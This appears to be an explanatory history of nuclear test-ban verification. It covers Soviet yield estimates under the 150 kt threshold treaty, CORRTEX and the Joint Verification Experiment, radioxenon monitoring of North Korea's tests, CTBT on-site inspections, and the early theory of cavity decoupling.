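Suppose the Soviet Union sets off 150 kt at Balapan. The logarithm of 150 is 2.18, so the magnitude is 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.18, or about 6.08. An analyst who has only the Nevada formula would solve 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* and get a logarithm of about 2.67, or a yield of about 470 kt, so a legal test would appear to exceed the limit by a factor of three. Another pair of formulas, from the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), gives about 420 kt.

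The simplest remedy is to subtract a fixed amount, the bias correction, from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The right amount depends somewhat on yield: by the formulas above, magnitudes at the two sites differ by 0.53 units at 1 kt but by 0.40 at 150 kt. The table shows the yield an analyst would report for the same legal 150 kt test with different corrections.

| Bias correction | Estimated yield of a 150 kt Soviet test |
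|---|---|
| None | 470 kt |
| 0.2 | 265 kt |
| 0.3 | 200 kt |
| 0.4 | 150 kt |
| 0.5 | 113 kt |

Each tenth of a magnitude unit changes the yield estimate by about a third, so seismologists who agreed that a correction was necessary could still disagree about whether the Soviet Union was cheating.

### Hot rock under Nevada

The Nevada site lies in a geologically young region that moving tectonic plates are still deforming. The rock deep beneath it is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the energy of P-waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so it lets far more of that energy through.

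The rock around the device also affects the size of the P-waves. According to *Seismic magnitudes of underground nuclear explosions*, P-waves from one group of explosions, including American tests in Nevada granite, were about three times as large as those from explosions of the same yield in tuff, rhyolite and shale. The slope *b* can also change with yield, because larger explosions produce a different mix of frequencies, only some of which count toward mb. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) shows the Nevada line bending at about 50 kt for this reason.

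American officials had early evidence of the problem from the 1965 LONGSHOT test in Alaska, which had a yield of 80 kt but for which the Nevada formula gave 300 kt. To find the right correction for Soviet tests without knowing their yields, seismologists looked for measurements that the hot rock hardly affected.

Surface waves provided one such measurement, because they mostly bypass the deep rock. Evernden and Marsh calculated the yields of 33 Soviet tests from surface waves, using a formula that they considered valid for hard rock anywhere. P-waves and the uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as high. The two sets of estimates agreed best when Evernden and Marsh subtracted 0.35 magnitude units from the P-wave magnitudes at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Arctic site, and 0.45 at Semipalatinsk.

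The arrival times of earthquake waves provided a separate check. Hot rock both slows and weakens P-waves, and Soviet bulletins had listed arrival times at a station in Semipalatinsk for decades. This method also gave a correction of about 0.45. Other methods gave somewhat lower values, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment put the general offset between American and Soviet sites at 0.3 to 0.4.

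American intelligence provided a check from outside seismology, estimating that the warheads on new Soviet missiles had yields of 300 to 600 kt. With a correction of 0.2, five large tests at Novaya Zemlya before the limit took effect had calculated yields of 600 to 800 kt, which matched no known purpose. With a correction of 0.35, the yields were 400 to 500 kt, within the intelligence estimate. This evidence is weaker than the seismic measurements because it assumes that Soviet designers tested those warheads at full yield, but it also supports the larger correction.

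### The 150 kt treaty and its long wait

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on July 3, 1974. They had failed to reach an agreement on strategic arms and wanted something to show for the summit. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kt. Nixon proposed 100 kt in Moscow. Overnight, Henry Kissinger learned that the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150 kt, and he raised the figure before the Soviet side had answered.

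Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits, so verification probably did not determine the choice. A limit of 150 kt interfered little with the American weapons program. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because the United States could no longer set off its largest explosions in Nevada, while the Soviet Union could still test large ones at Novaya Zemlya.

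The two governments delayed the treaty's start until March 31, 1976, so that they could first negotiate the companion treaty on peaceful explosions. Both used the delay to test large weapons. The director of the Livermore weapons laboratory later testified that the United States got enough data in this period to certify the warheads for two new missiles, the MX and Trident II, and that it normally assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

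The negotiators had foreseen the problem of calibration. Under the original protocol, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct part of their sites. But the exchange was to follow ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty.

The reasons for the delay changed from one president to the next. Gerald Ford sent both treaties to the Senate in July 1976. Jimmy Carter withdrew them because he wanted a complete ban, and his officials feared that opponents would attach conditions to ratification that would make a complete ban harder to reach. Ronald Reagan opposed further limits on testing, and Van der Vink and Paine argue that his administration avoided early ratification because ratifying the treaties would have turned attention to stricter limits. The Senate twice failed to complete ratification, and some senators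 said that the United States could not measure Soviet tests accurately enough. The exchange of yields that might have reassured them therefore did not take place until June 1988.

### "Likely" violations

The Air Force center that monitors foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well above 150 kt as soon as the limit took effect. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that American yield estimates needed a bias correction. It recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating the yield of a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh give the official correction as 0.2 and say that the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40.

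By the calculation above, an analyst using that value would estimate the yield of a legal 150 kt test at about 265 kt. The panel's choice made a real violation less likely to look legal, but also made legal tests look like violations. That trade-off is reasonable for an intelligence agency that wants to know the worst case, but the resulting estimates are a poor basis for accusing another government of cheating.

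From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150 kt limit. Critics also pointed out that the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk had magnitudes of about 5.8 in the first two years of the limit but reached 6.2 after that. If the earlier tests had been at the limit, the later ones must have been far over it.

The Office of Technology Assessment lists other explanations. A similar rise had occurred at Semipalatinsk in the two years before the limit, and the Soviet Union may have been moving its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya. Some people speculated that the increase coincided with a change in the official American method of estimating yields. The argument also holds only if Soviet testers had started right at the limit, and nobody outside the Soviet Union knew whether they had.

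Better estimates of the largest tests mostly removed the apparent violations. Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated the yields of the six largest Semipalatinsk explosions between 1976 and 1986 with a correction of 0.35. P-waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kt, averaging 153 kt, and adding surface waves where available lowered the average to 150 kt. Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction, 0.45, but still got an average of about 175 kt for five large tests since 1978, so the choice of magnitudes and yield curve evidently mattered too. They thought seismological details would explain the excess, and argued that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kt instead of 150 kt.

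The *Executive Summary* of the 1988 study gives best estimates above 150 kt for about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests right at 150 kt, about half of its tests will measure slightly high. Livermore scientists who studied the distribution of Soviet yields concluded that it was consistent with compliance. Their view deserves some weight because a weapons laboratory had no obvious interest in clearing the Soviet Union.

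The US government raised its bias correction several times in the decade before 1988, but the accusations continued. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, told a House committee that the evidence had strengthened the earlier findings. When asked to explain, Burns said that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and added, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating." That reasoning is mistaken, because an inability to confirm compliance is not evidence of a violation. In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit.

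### What a factor of two means

Officials usually described the accuracy of seismic estimates as "a factor of two". This meant that if the true yield was 150 kt, 95% of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kt. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered this good enough because they thought they would detect repeated tests above the limit, and that a single one would bring little military benefit.

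In 1987 Robert Barker, who led the American delegation to the testing talks, described the same uncertainty to the Senate in a more alarming way, saying that a Soviet test measured at 150 kt might, "with 95 percent probability", have a yield as high as 300 kt. But 300 kt is at the upper edge of the range. Van der Vink and Paine point out that a 300 kt test has only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 kt or less, and an equal chance of measuring more than 600 kt, so a government planning to cheat could not count on a low measurement.

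A program of smaller violations would also be risky. With random errors of this size, a 200 kt test has about a 21% chance of being measured at 150 kt or less. If the errors are independent, the chance that four such tests would all be measured at 150 kt or less is about 0.2%.

An error in the bias correction is different because it affects every test at a site in the same way. The Americans had subtracted too little, which made Soviet tests look larger than they were. If they had subtracted too much, Soviet testers could have exceeded the limit for years without appearing to, because the Soviet Union knew its own yields and could have used published magnitudes to work out how far off the American estimates were. That possibility is the most serious version of the officials' worry.

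Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining P-waves with surface waves and with Lg waves, which travel mainly through the crust. If three methods each have an uncertainty factor of two and their errors are independent, the combined factor is 2 raised to the power 1/√3, or about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismologists could already achieve a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for large Soviet tests, and could reach 1.3, as in Nevada, once they had calibrated the Soviet site with explosions of known yield.

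### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. These were the first American instruments close to the site. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and did not resume until February 1987, so the stations at first had no Soviet nuclear tests to record.

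They could still help with the bias correction. A P-wave from a distant earthquake that comes up through the mantle to a station beside the test site crosses the same deep rock as a P-wave going down from a test, so its strength shows how much energy that rock absorbs. Evernden and Marsh described such recordings as the ideal way to measure the bias, but the Soviet Union had never published any.

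In September 1987 the two sides set off three chemical explosions in Kazakhstan. Khalturin and colleagues list two of 9 tons, with magnitudes of 3.05 and 3.1, and one of 20 tons that blew out of the ground and registered only 2.7. For a 9-ton explosion, the Nevada formula predicts about 2.3 and the Balapan formula about 2.9. Both formulas describe far larger nuclear explosions, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that Kazakh rock transmits P-waves well. The 20-ton blast shows how much the signal weakens when the explosion isn't contained underground.

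These stations showed that the Soviet government, which in 1963 would accept no more than three sealed seismic stations, would now let American scientists work near its main test site. The stations did not determine whether any past test had exceeded 150 kt. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, although Barker had told senators that year that seismologists had "no hard data" on Soviet yields. A consortium of American universities made its own agreement with the Soviet Academy in 1988, and by the early 1990s stations were operating across the former Soviet Union.

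### CORRTEX and the Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site, with a method called CORRTEX. A crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole drilled about 10 m from the one that holds the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave expands through the rock and crushes the cable from the bottom up. Analysts track the cable's remaining length by sending electrical pulses down it. From this they calculate the speed of the shock wave and then estimate the yield, since a larger explosion produces a faster shock wave.

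Analysts can then use an empirical formula from the Los Alamos laboratory:

*R* = 6.29 *W*^(1/3) (*t* / *W*^(1/3))^0.475

*R* is the radius of the shock wave in meters, *W* the yield in kilotons and *t* the time in thousandths of a second. For two thousandths of a second after the explosion, the formula gives a radius of 21.0 m for a yield of 150 kt and 22.1 m for 200 kt. An error of about one meter in the position of the cable can therefore change the estimate by 50 kt, so the crew has to survey a hole hundreds of meters deep very accurately.

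The formula works only during a short interval when the shock wave travels at nearly the same speed in different kinds of rock. American scientists had established this for the rocks at their own test sites, mostly in Nevada. For one small explosion in dry alluvium, the formula gave only 30% to 82% of the true yield. The position of the device inside its canister could also distort the result, so the visiting team would need information about the test and some control over its layout.

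CORRTEX, like seismology, estimates yield from the motion of rock, although officials called it a direct measurement. They claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kt, the same as the Office of Technology Assessment expected from seismology at a calibrated site. The cable's one clear advantage is that a team can use it to check the yield of a calibration explosion without relying on the host's word. It is useless against secret tests, because the host has to invite the team and let it drill a hole beforehand.

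Experts from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with verification. At the Washington summit that December, the two governments agreed to try out their methods together. Each would conduct a nuclear explosion at its own site while scientists from both sides measured the yield. In January 1988 a Soviet delegation visited Nevada, where the Americans showed them the CORRTEX equipment. The foreign ministers met in Moscow at the end of May and signed the agreement for the Joint Verification Experiment.

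The American explosion, KEARSARGE, took place on August 17, 1988. According to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*, seven leading Soviet nuclear scientists watched from the control room with the director of Los Alamos, Siegfried Hecker, who worried that the bomb would fizzle in front of them. The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk in September.

According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, the CORRTEX cables in Nevada gave about 155 and 163 kt, slightly over the legal limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kt, and pointed out that the United States had committed a "violation" according to its own favored method. The State Department replied that the test conformed to the treaty. It may well have, because an uncertainty factor of 1.3 easily covers the difference. But American officials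 were now asking others to allow for measurement error, as seismologists had urged them to do for Soviet tests.

The public learned less about the Soviet explosion. The Soviet government gave the United States the yields of that explosion and five earlier tests, and reportedly did not object to publication, but the American government would not release the figures. A Soviet journal provided some independent evidence by publishing the yields of many past tests. For four of these, the published yields could be compared with estimates from Lg waves recorded in Norway, and all four agreed to within a factor of 1.3. The sample is small and the yields were the Soviet government's own, but the result supports what seismologists had claimed.

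Once the Americans had calibrated the Soviet test site, they could also recalculate the yields of earlier tests there. The Office of Technology Assessment notes the argument that a Soviet government with years of violations to hide would not have offered them access.

The experiment also built the confidence that made ratification possible, according to *Joint Verification Experiment*, an online history of cooperation between the two countries' laboratories. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered the personal contact with American nuclear physicists more important than the measuring procedures.

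### Was the caution honest?

Van der Vink and Paine accuse the Reagan and Bush administrations of misrepresenting the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. In their account, officials first overstated the weaknesses of seismology, then blocked the collection of data that might have answered their doubts. They also see a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether a treaty was verifiable opposed further limits on testing.

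Other evidence also supports the charge. Frank Gaffney, a senior Pentagon official who had just left the administration, wrote in 1988 that colleagues who hoped to slow progress toward a test ban saw the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues". The method could not detect secret tests, so working on it took time away from work on a complete ban. The administration's witnesses also called the Office of Technology Assessment's study "flawed" but gave Congress no technical evidence for this, even when a House committee asked for it. In an unusual step, the committee's chairman criticized them in the published record of the hearing.

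Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either. Van der Vink had directed the study that the administration attacked. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up the stations in Kazakhstan and sued to obtain the Soviet yield figures.

There were also serious reasons for caution. Until 1988 nobody in the West had independently measured the yield of a Soviet test, and most of the evidence for the bias was indirect. Strain released from the rock could also distort the surface waves that seismologists used to check the P-waves. Even Evernden and Marsh, who were sure that the official correction was too small, calculated an average of 175 kt for the largest recent tests. The original protocol promised an exchange of yields, but many experts doubted their value because it gave neither side a way to check the other's figures, a problem that CORRTEX could solve.

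This case justifies asking for access to the test site, and perhaps choosing a low correction in a worst-case estimate, but not calling violations likely, particularly after the government's own revisions had weakened the evidence. Nor does it explain why the White House turned down seismic stations that the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept. It is therefore well established that officials misused the uncertainty. It is harder to know how many did so deliberately, since some may simply have distrusted Moscow and misunderstood the statistics.

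By 1990 the two governments had negotiated new protocols that let each side measure the other's larger explosions at the test site. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on September 25. But the Soviet Union conducted its last nuclear test on October 24, seven weeks before the treaties took effect, so American teams never measured a Soviet weapon test under the new protocols.

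## Showing that an explosion was nuclear

Everyone agreed that the Soviet explosions in the dispute over the 150 kt limit were nuclear. Under a complete ban, a monitor may have to prove this. Seismologists cannot do so alone, because a large chemical charge fired all at once makes much the same waves. Very large explosions are easy to identify as nuclear, because nobody could bury that much TNT unnoticed. For an explosion of a few kilotons or less, the best proof is radioactive material from the device.

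### Xenon from a buried explosion

When uranium or plutonium nuclei split, the fragments include radioactive forms of many elements. An explosion in the open air scatters them as fine particles. According to the National Research Council, monitoring stations can use filters to detect these particles from an explosion of only about one ton. An underground explosion leaves nearly all the particles trapped in the rock. Xenon is harder to trap because it is a noble gas and hardly reacts with anything on its way up.

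Some xenon may vent through cracks soon after the explosion. More can seep out over weeks or months as the weather changes the air pressure. Gas in the cracks rises when the pressure falls, and not all of it goes back down when the pressure recovers. People working at the test site can also let gas out.

Monitors measure four isotopes, or varieties, of xenon. An "m" after the number marks a nucleus with extra energy that it later gives off. The table shows how much of each isotope remains after 3, 14 and 55 days, calculated from half-lives published by the Nautilus Institute, an American research organization. The CTBTO's stations detected xenon from two North Korean tests about 14 and 55 days after the explosions.

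| Isotope | Half-life | Left after 3 days | Left after 14 days | Left after 55 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours | 0.4% | Practically none | Practically none |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days | 39% | 1.2% | Practically none |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days | 67% | 16% | 0.07% |
| Xenon-131m | 11.9 days | 84% | 44% | 4% |

Xenon-133 is the usual evidence, because an explosion makes a lot of it and it lasts long enough to cross an ocean. The table is simplified, since radioactive iodine from the explosion keeps decaying into xenon for some time, and analysts have to account for that.

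### Counting the gas

A sampler pumps air through a material that traps xenon, such as charcoal. It then heats the material to release the xenon, purifies the gas and passes it into a small cell surrounded by radiation detectors. A decaying xenon nucleus often emits an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray at almost the same instant. Many samplers count only pairs that arrive together, which excludes most of the background radiation. The energies of the pair show which isotope it came from.

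The National Research Council puts the stations' detection limit at 0.1 to 0.2 millibecquerels per cubic meter of air, where a millibecquerel is one decay every 1,000 seconds on average. At the higher figure, a cubic meter of air contains about 130 atoms of xenon-133, and one of them decays roughly every 83 minutes.

This technology is newer than the treaty. When the CTBTO's staff began work in 1997, nobody sold a machine that met the network's requirements, so suitable ones had to be developed through an international experiment. The treaty provides for 80 stations that collect particles but initially requires only 40 of them to measure xenon.

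### Tracing the gas to a source

Detecting radioactive xenon shows that fission occurred, but fission also happens in reactors. Fresh gas from an explosion contains relatively more of the short-lived xenon isotopes than gas from a power reactor. An explosion makes its fission products in an instant, while a reactor runs for months, so its longer-lived isotopes build up and its short-lived ones decay about as fast as they form.

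The ratio between two isotopes also gives the age of the gas. Xenon-133 decays faster than xenon-131m, so once the gas has separated from the iodine, the amount of xenon-131m relative to xenon-133 doubles about every nine days.

Medical-isotope plants cause the most confusion. They put uranium in a reactor for a few days and then dissolve it to extract isotopes for hospital scans, which releases xenon. Because the uranium has spent so little time in the reactor, the xenon's isotope ratios can look like those from an explosion. The CTBTO's analysts rank detections from 1 to 5, with 5 the most suspicious. According to the National Research Council, a few detections a year get a 5 even though they come from sources such as medical-isotope reactors.

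To narrow down the source, analysts use a computer to run the recorded winds backward from the station, starting from the hours when it collected the sample. This usually gives a broad region where the air could have come from, so they check whether seismologists have located an explosion there at a suitable time. They can also run the winds forward from a suspicious event to predict where the gas will go. The US Air Force uses such predictions to fly aircraft into a possible plume and collect particles and xenon.

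The CTBTO calculated that, on average, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 39 xenon-measuring stations would detect a 1 kt underground explosion within 14 days. Measuring xenon at all 80 radionuclide stations would raise this to nearly 97%. But the calculation assumes that 10% of the xenon escapes promptly, far more than a well-contained test releases.

### What sound and satellites add

The International Monitoring System also has 11 stations that detect underwater sound, six with underwater microphones and five with seismometers on islands. These are enough to detect explosions of less than one ton in most of the world's oceans, because much of the deep ocean has a layer in which sound can cross whole oceans. Sound travels most slowly in this layer, so waves that leave it bend back in. An underwater explosion also makes a gas bubble that expands and contracts as it rises, which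 creates a repeating pattern in the sound. Neither the sound nor the pattern shows whether the explosion was nuclear, but large chemical explosions at sea are extremely rare, and a nuclear explosion would release a lot of radioactive material into the water and air.

Another 60 stations, when complete, will record infrasound, which is sound too low-pitched for people to hear, mainly to detect explosions in the atmosphere. With 42 stations working, the network could detect a 1 kt explosion in the air over 80% of the Earth's surface. The ground above a buried explosion also moves the air, so infrasound can sometimes support the seismic evidence.

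Sensors on American satellites, including GPS satellites, are designed to detect the flash and radio pulse of a nuclear explosion in the air and the radiation from one in space. These sensors belong to American national technical means, not to the CTBTO's network, and they do not help detect a contained underground test. Satellite photographs may help by showing preparations at the test site.

### North Korea's six tests

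North Korea (officially the DPRK) tested six nuclear devices at one site between 2006 and 2017 and announced them all. It has never signed the CTBT, so it did not break that treaty, but the UN Security Council described the 2013 test as "a grave violation" of the Council's resolutions, according to the CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013). The six tests show how the monitoring network performs when a country has few earthquakes and does not try to hide its explosions. They are a weaker guide to how the network would perform if a country tried carefully to hide a test.

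| Test | Magnitude | Seismic stations that contributed | Location uncertainty | Radioactive gas at CTBTO stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 880 km² | Xenon-133 after about two weeks |
| May 25, 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | 265 km² | None |
| February 12, 2013 | 4.9 | 94 | 181 km² | Xenon-131m and xenon-133 after 55 days |
| January 6, 2016 | 4.85 | 77 | 214 km² | Inconclusive |
| September 9, 2016 | 5.1 | More than 100 | – | None reported |
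| September 3, 2017 | 6.1 | 131 | 109 km² | None |

The locations became more precise as the CTBTO added stations and the explosions grew. Even in 2006, the estimated area of the explosion was small enough for an inspection under the treaty. Classifying the explosions was harder than locating them. The routine comparison of surface waves with P-waves nearly screened out the 2006 and 2009 tests as earthquakes, and the CTBTO adopted a new rule in 2010.

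When North Korea conducted its 2006 test, only ten noble-gas monitoring stations were working, none of them nearby. Wind models predicted that xenon from the test would reach Yellowknife, in northern Canada, on October 22 and peak on October 23 and 27. The station measured raised levels of xenon-133 on October 21 and 25, with lower values in between. Specialists at the CTBTO ruled out known sources nearer the station and concluded that the Korean explosion was the most realistic explanation. The double peak fits the prediction well, but it doesn't show exactly when the xenon was released, because the models gave the same pattern for releases up to two days later. The station also detected only one xenon isotope, so there was no isotope ratio to check.

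Samples taken closer to the test gave stronger evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's 2009 Nuclear Test* (2010), Swedish researchers flew equipment to South Korea and began collecting air within three days. They found radioactive xenon in every sample, including xenon-133 and the shorter-lived xenon-133m. American intelligence found radioactive debris in air collected two days after the test, and officials told the press that the device had used plutonium.

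After North Korea's 2009 test, the CTBTO expected the first gas to reach its stations between June 1 and 3 (*Homing in on the event*, 2009), but it detected none that it could attribute to the test. The CTBTO's *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event* (2009) reports that experts inferred less than a thousandth of the xenon had vented. That is at least a hundred times less than was assumed in the 88% calculation. North Korean engineers may have learned from the first test how to contain the gas, or just been lucky. The larger yield may also have helped, because a bigger explosion can more easily form the cage of compressed rock that holds the gas in.

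American intelligence said that North Korea's 2009 explosion was "probably" nuclear, and some people wondered whether it was a bluff. Geoffrey Forden of MIT calculated that about four 10-ton truckloads a day could fill a chamber with 2,500 tons of TNT in two months, and thought that the West might not notice. The seismologist Paul Richards considered this highly implausible, because several thousand tons would have had to explode all at once and the preparations would have attracted attention. Richards has the better argument, but it is based on what North Korea could plausibly have done. In 2010 the Congressional Research Service still called the question unresolved.

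**2013.** The station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 km from the test site, detected two xenon isotopes 55 days after the explosion, and a Russian station at Ussuriysk found lower levels. The CTBTO (2013) reported that the ratio of the isotopes was consistent with nuclear fission more than 50 days earlier and that the winds made the test site a possible source, but its experts had not yet ruled out a reactor. A later analysis, *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2014), found that the readings were unlike any others in the two stations' history. It concluded that the gas had probably come from the test and escaped in more than one release about seven weeks afterward.

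After North Korea's January 2016 test, several xenon readings could have come from either the explosion or another source, so the CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) called them inconclusive. The 2017 explosion was far larger. According to the CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), the cavity apparently collapsed about eight minutes later, and the monitoring network had recorded more than 30 aftershocks by April 2018, but neither the test nor the aftershocks produced detectable radioactivity.

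The CTBTO says an explosion can be classified as nuclear only once stations detect radioactivity from it. That rule is too strict for North Korea's 2017 test, which was too large to have plausibly been a conventional explosion. NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) estimated a yield of 250 kt, and bringing in that much TNT at Forden's rate of 40 tons a day would have taken 17 years.

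By 2013 the CTBTO's network had 30 stations that could detect radioactive xenon, three times as many as in 2006, but it linked gas to only two of North Korea's six tests. More stations help only if enough gas escapes. The National Research Council had estimated that in at least half of all tests near 1 kt or larger, xenon escaping soon after the explosion might be detectable outside the test site. The CTBTO's stations detected such early gas only from the 2006 test. Six tests by the same engineers in the same place are too few to refute the estimate, but a government shouldn't count on gas to expose a test.

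### Inspecting the site

Inspectors at the site could find gas that never reaches a distant station, because concentrations just above an explosion are many times higher. Under the CTBT, any member state could request an inspection, using data from the International Monitoring System or its own national technical means. At least 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's Executive Council would have to approve. The treaty gives no state a veto and sets no yearly quota on inspections, so it avoids the two disputes that blocked agreement in 1958–63. But abstaining has the same effect as voting no, so 22 members could stop an inspection without voting against it. Some critics doubt that a request would ever get 30 votes.

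A team of up to 40 inspectors would have 60 days to search an area of no more than 1,000 square kilometers, and could ask for another 70. They would start by looking for disturbed ground from the air and on foot. They would also set out portable seismometers, because small tremors from the cracked rock and the collapsing cavity help locate the explosion.

The inspectors would then sample gas from the soil in the most promising places. Xenon-133 from a 1 kt explosion should remain detectable for up to 150 days. They would also look for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion strike calcium in the rock. Argon-37 is a very specific sign of an underground nuclear explosion. Its half-life is 35 days, so about 5% of it is left after 150 days. If the team could locate the explosion to within about 100 meters, it could ask the Council for permission to drill for radioactive rock.

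The host government could restrict access to places of up to 4 square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total. The National Research Council thought this might even help the inspectors by showing them where to look, since they could still take measurements about 1 km from the center of such a place. It concluded that an inspection would very probably find evidence of an explosion above 0.1 kt if the team had a precise location and nobody obstructed its work. The chances would be low for much smaller explosions. The Council also expected that if the United States had enough evidence to request an inspection, it would probably already know whether the explosion was nuclear. The inspection would then be most useful for convincing other governments.

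Because the treaty is not in force, the CTBTO has only been able to practice. It held large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008, in Jordan in 2014 and in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026. The Kazakh exercise showed that gas sampling and communications, among other things, needed more work. The organization shipped about 150 tonnes of equipment to Namibia, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) reports that the teams there searched about 900 square kilometers for planted sites.

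Some participants played the inspectors and others played the government under inspection. The organizers used no nuclear material, so the exercise tested logistics and negotiation better than it tested the chances of finding gas from a real nuclear explosion. An exercise also cannot show how a government with something to hide would behave.

### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

By November 2026, 188 states had signed the CTBT, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Tonga's ratification that year brought the number of parties to 179, but the treaty still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to enter into force. According to The Korea Times, the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified the treaty but revoked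 its ratification in 2023.

Nine of the 44 had also not ratified in 2009. Indonesia has since ratified and Russia has withdrawn its ratification, so the total is still nine. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, partly over doubts about verification and partly over whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing. North Korea can single-handedly prevent inspections under the treaty anywhere in the world by refusing to ratify.

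The monitoring network already operates under a preparatory commission of the states that have signed the treaty, even though the treaty has not taken effect. All of these states have access to the network's data, and each decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test. States would still decide this for themselves if the treaty took effect, because it gives the CTBTO no power to declare a violation.

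The provisional arrangement has practical drawbacks. When the National Research Council reported in 2012, analysts worked only during business hours and took about ten days to issue their reviewed bulletins, instead of the two days that the treaty will require. The CTBTO was also limited to about 280 employees, most of whom had to leave after seven years, although analysts need several years to become proficient. The staff worked faster on the North Korean tests and met the two-day deadline for those in 2009 and 2013.

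Governments have supported the network even when they would not accept the treaty. The United States contributed $25 million of the CTBTO's $100 million budget in 2009, ten years after the Senate rejected the treaty. Russia hosts 32 of the network's 337 facilities and completed the last of them in December 2023, soon after revoking its ratification. In Chernenko's interview *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*, Floyd said that Russia still runs these stations and sends their data to Vienna.

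## Muffling an explosion in a cavity

North Korea did nothing to hide its explosions. A government that wanted to hide one would probably consider decoupling, which means firing the device in a large underground cavity. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this potentially the most effective way to evade a monitoring network. People have argued about decoupling since 1959 with very little evidence, because only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have tried it with nuclear devices, and only a few times.

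### Why a large cavity weakens the waves

In an ordinary underground test, the device is "tamped", or packed tightly in rock, and the explosion permanently pushes the rock outward, forming a cavity. At low frequencies, the strength of the seismic waves is roughly proportional to the volume of this new cavity.

Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, argued in 1959 that setting off an explosion in a big enough underground hole would muffle it. The hot gas would spread out and press on a much larger wall. If the pressure stayed low enough, the rock would give slightly and spring back, and far less energy would leave as seismic waves. Seismologists call such an explosion fully decoupled, although it still makes some waves.

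The cavity has to grow with the yield because the gas pressure is roughly proportional to the energy released divided by the cavity's volume. Ten times the yield needs ten times the volume to keep the pressure under the same limit, which for a sphere means a little over twice the diameter. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that a 5 kt explosion in salt would need a sphere about 86 m across.

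Once the cavity is large enough that the rock springs back everywhere, enlarging it further doesn't muffle the explosion any more. Doubling the volume halves the pressure, but a larger cavity also swells more for each unit of pressure, and the two effects cancel. This result appears in a March 1959 report by a panel that included Latter and Hans Bethe. Berkner sent the report to Eisenhower's science adviser in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*.

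The panel's theory predicted a signal about 700 times weaker than that of a tamped explosion like RAINIER, while Latter's best estimate was 300. But the panel would promise only "a factor of ten or more". The signals from two Nevada explosions in 1958, EVANS and TAMALPAIS, had already differed by a factor of ten at about the same yield, though nobody had tried to muffle either. The panel also admitted knowing nothing about how cracks in the rock would affect the result. And its theory predicted a shock in the ground about 30 times weaker than the one observed from explosions in the open air, a paradox the panel could not explain.

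Bethe and Latter presented the theory at Geneva late in 1959. The Soviet scientists eventually accepted it as theory but raised the objection, fair at the time, that nobody had shown it would work in practice.

### What the experiments measured

By March 1960 American scientists had finished COWBOY, a series of chemical explosions in salt. They fired charges of 9 to 900 kg, some in two spherical cavities and others tamped, meaning packed tightly into the salt. *Concealment of Underground Explosions* (Latter, 1960) reported that a tamped charge made a seismic signal about 120 times as large as the same charge in a big enough cavity.

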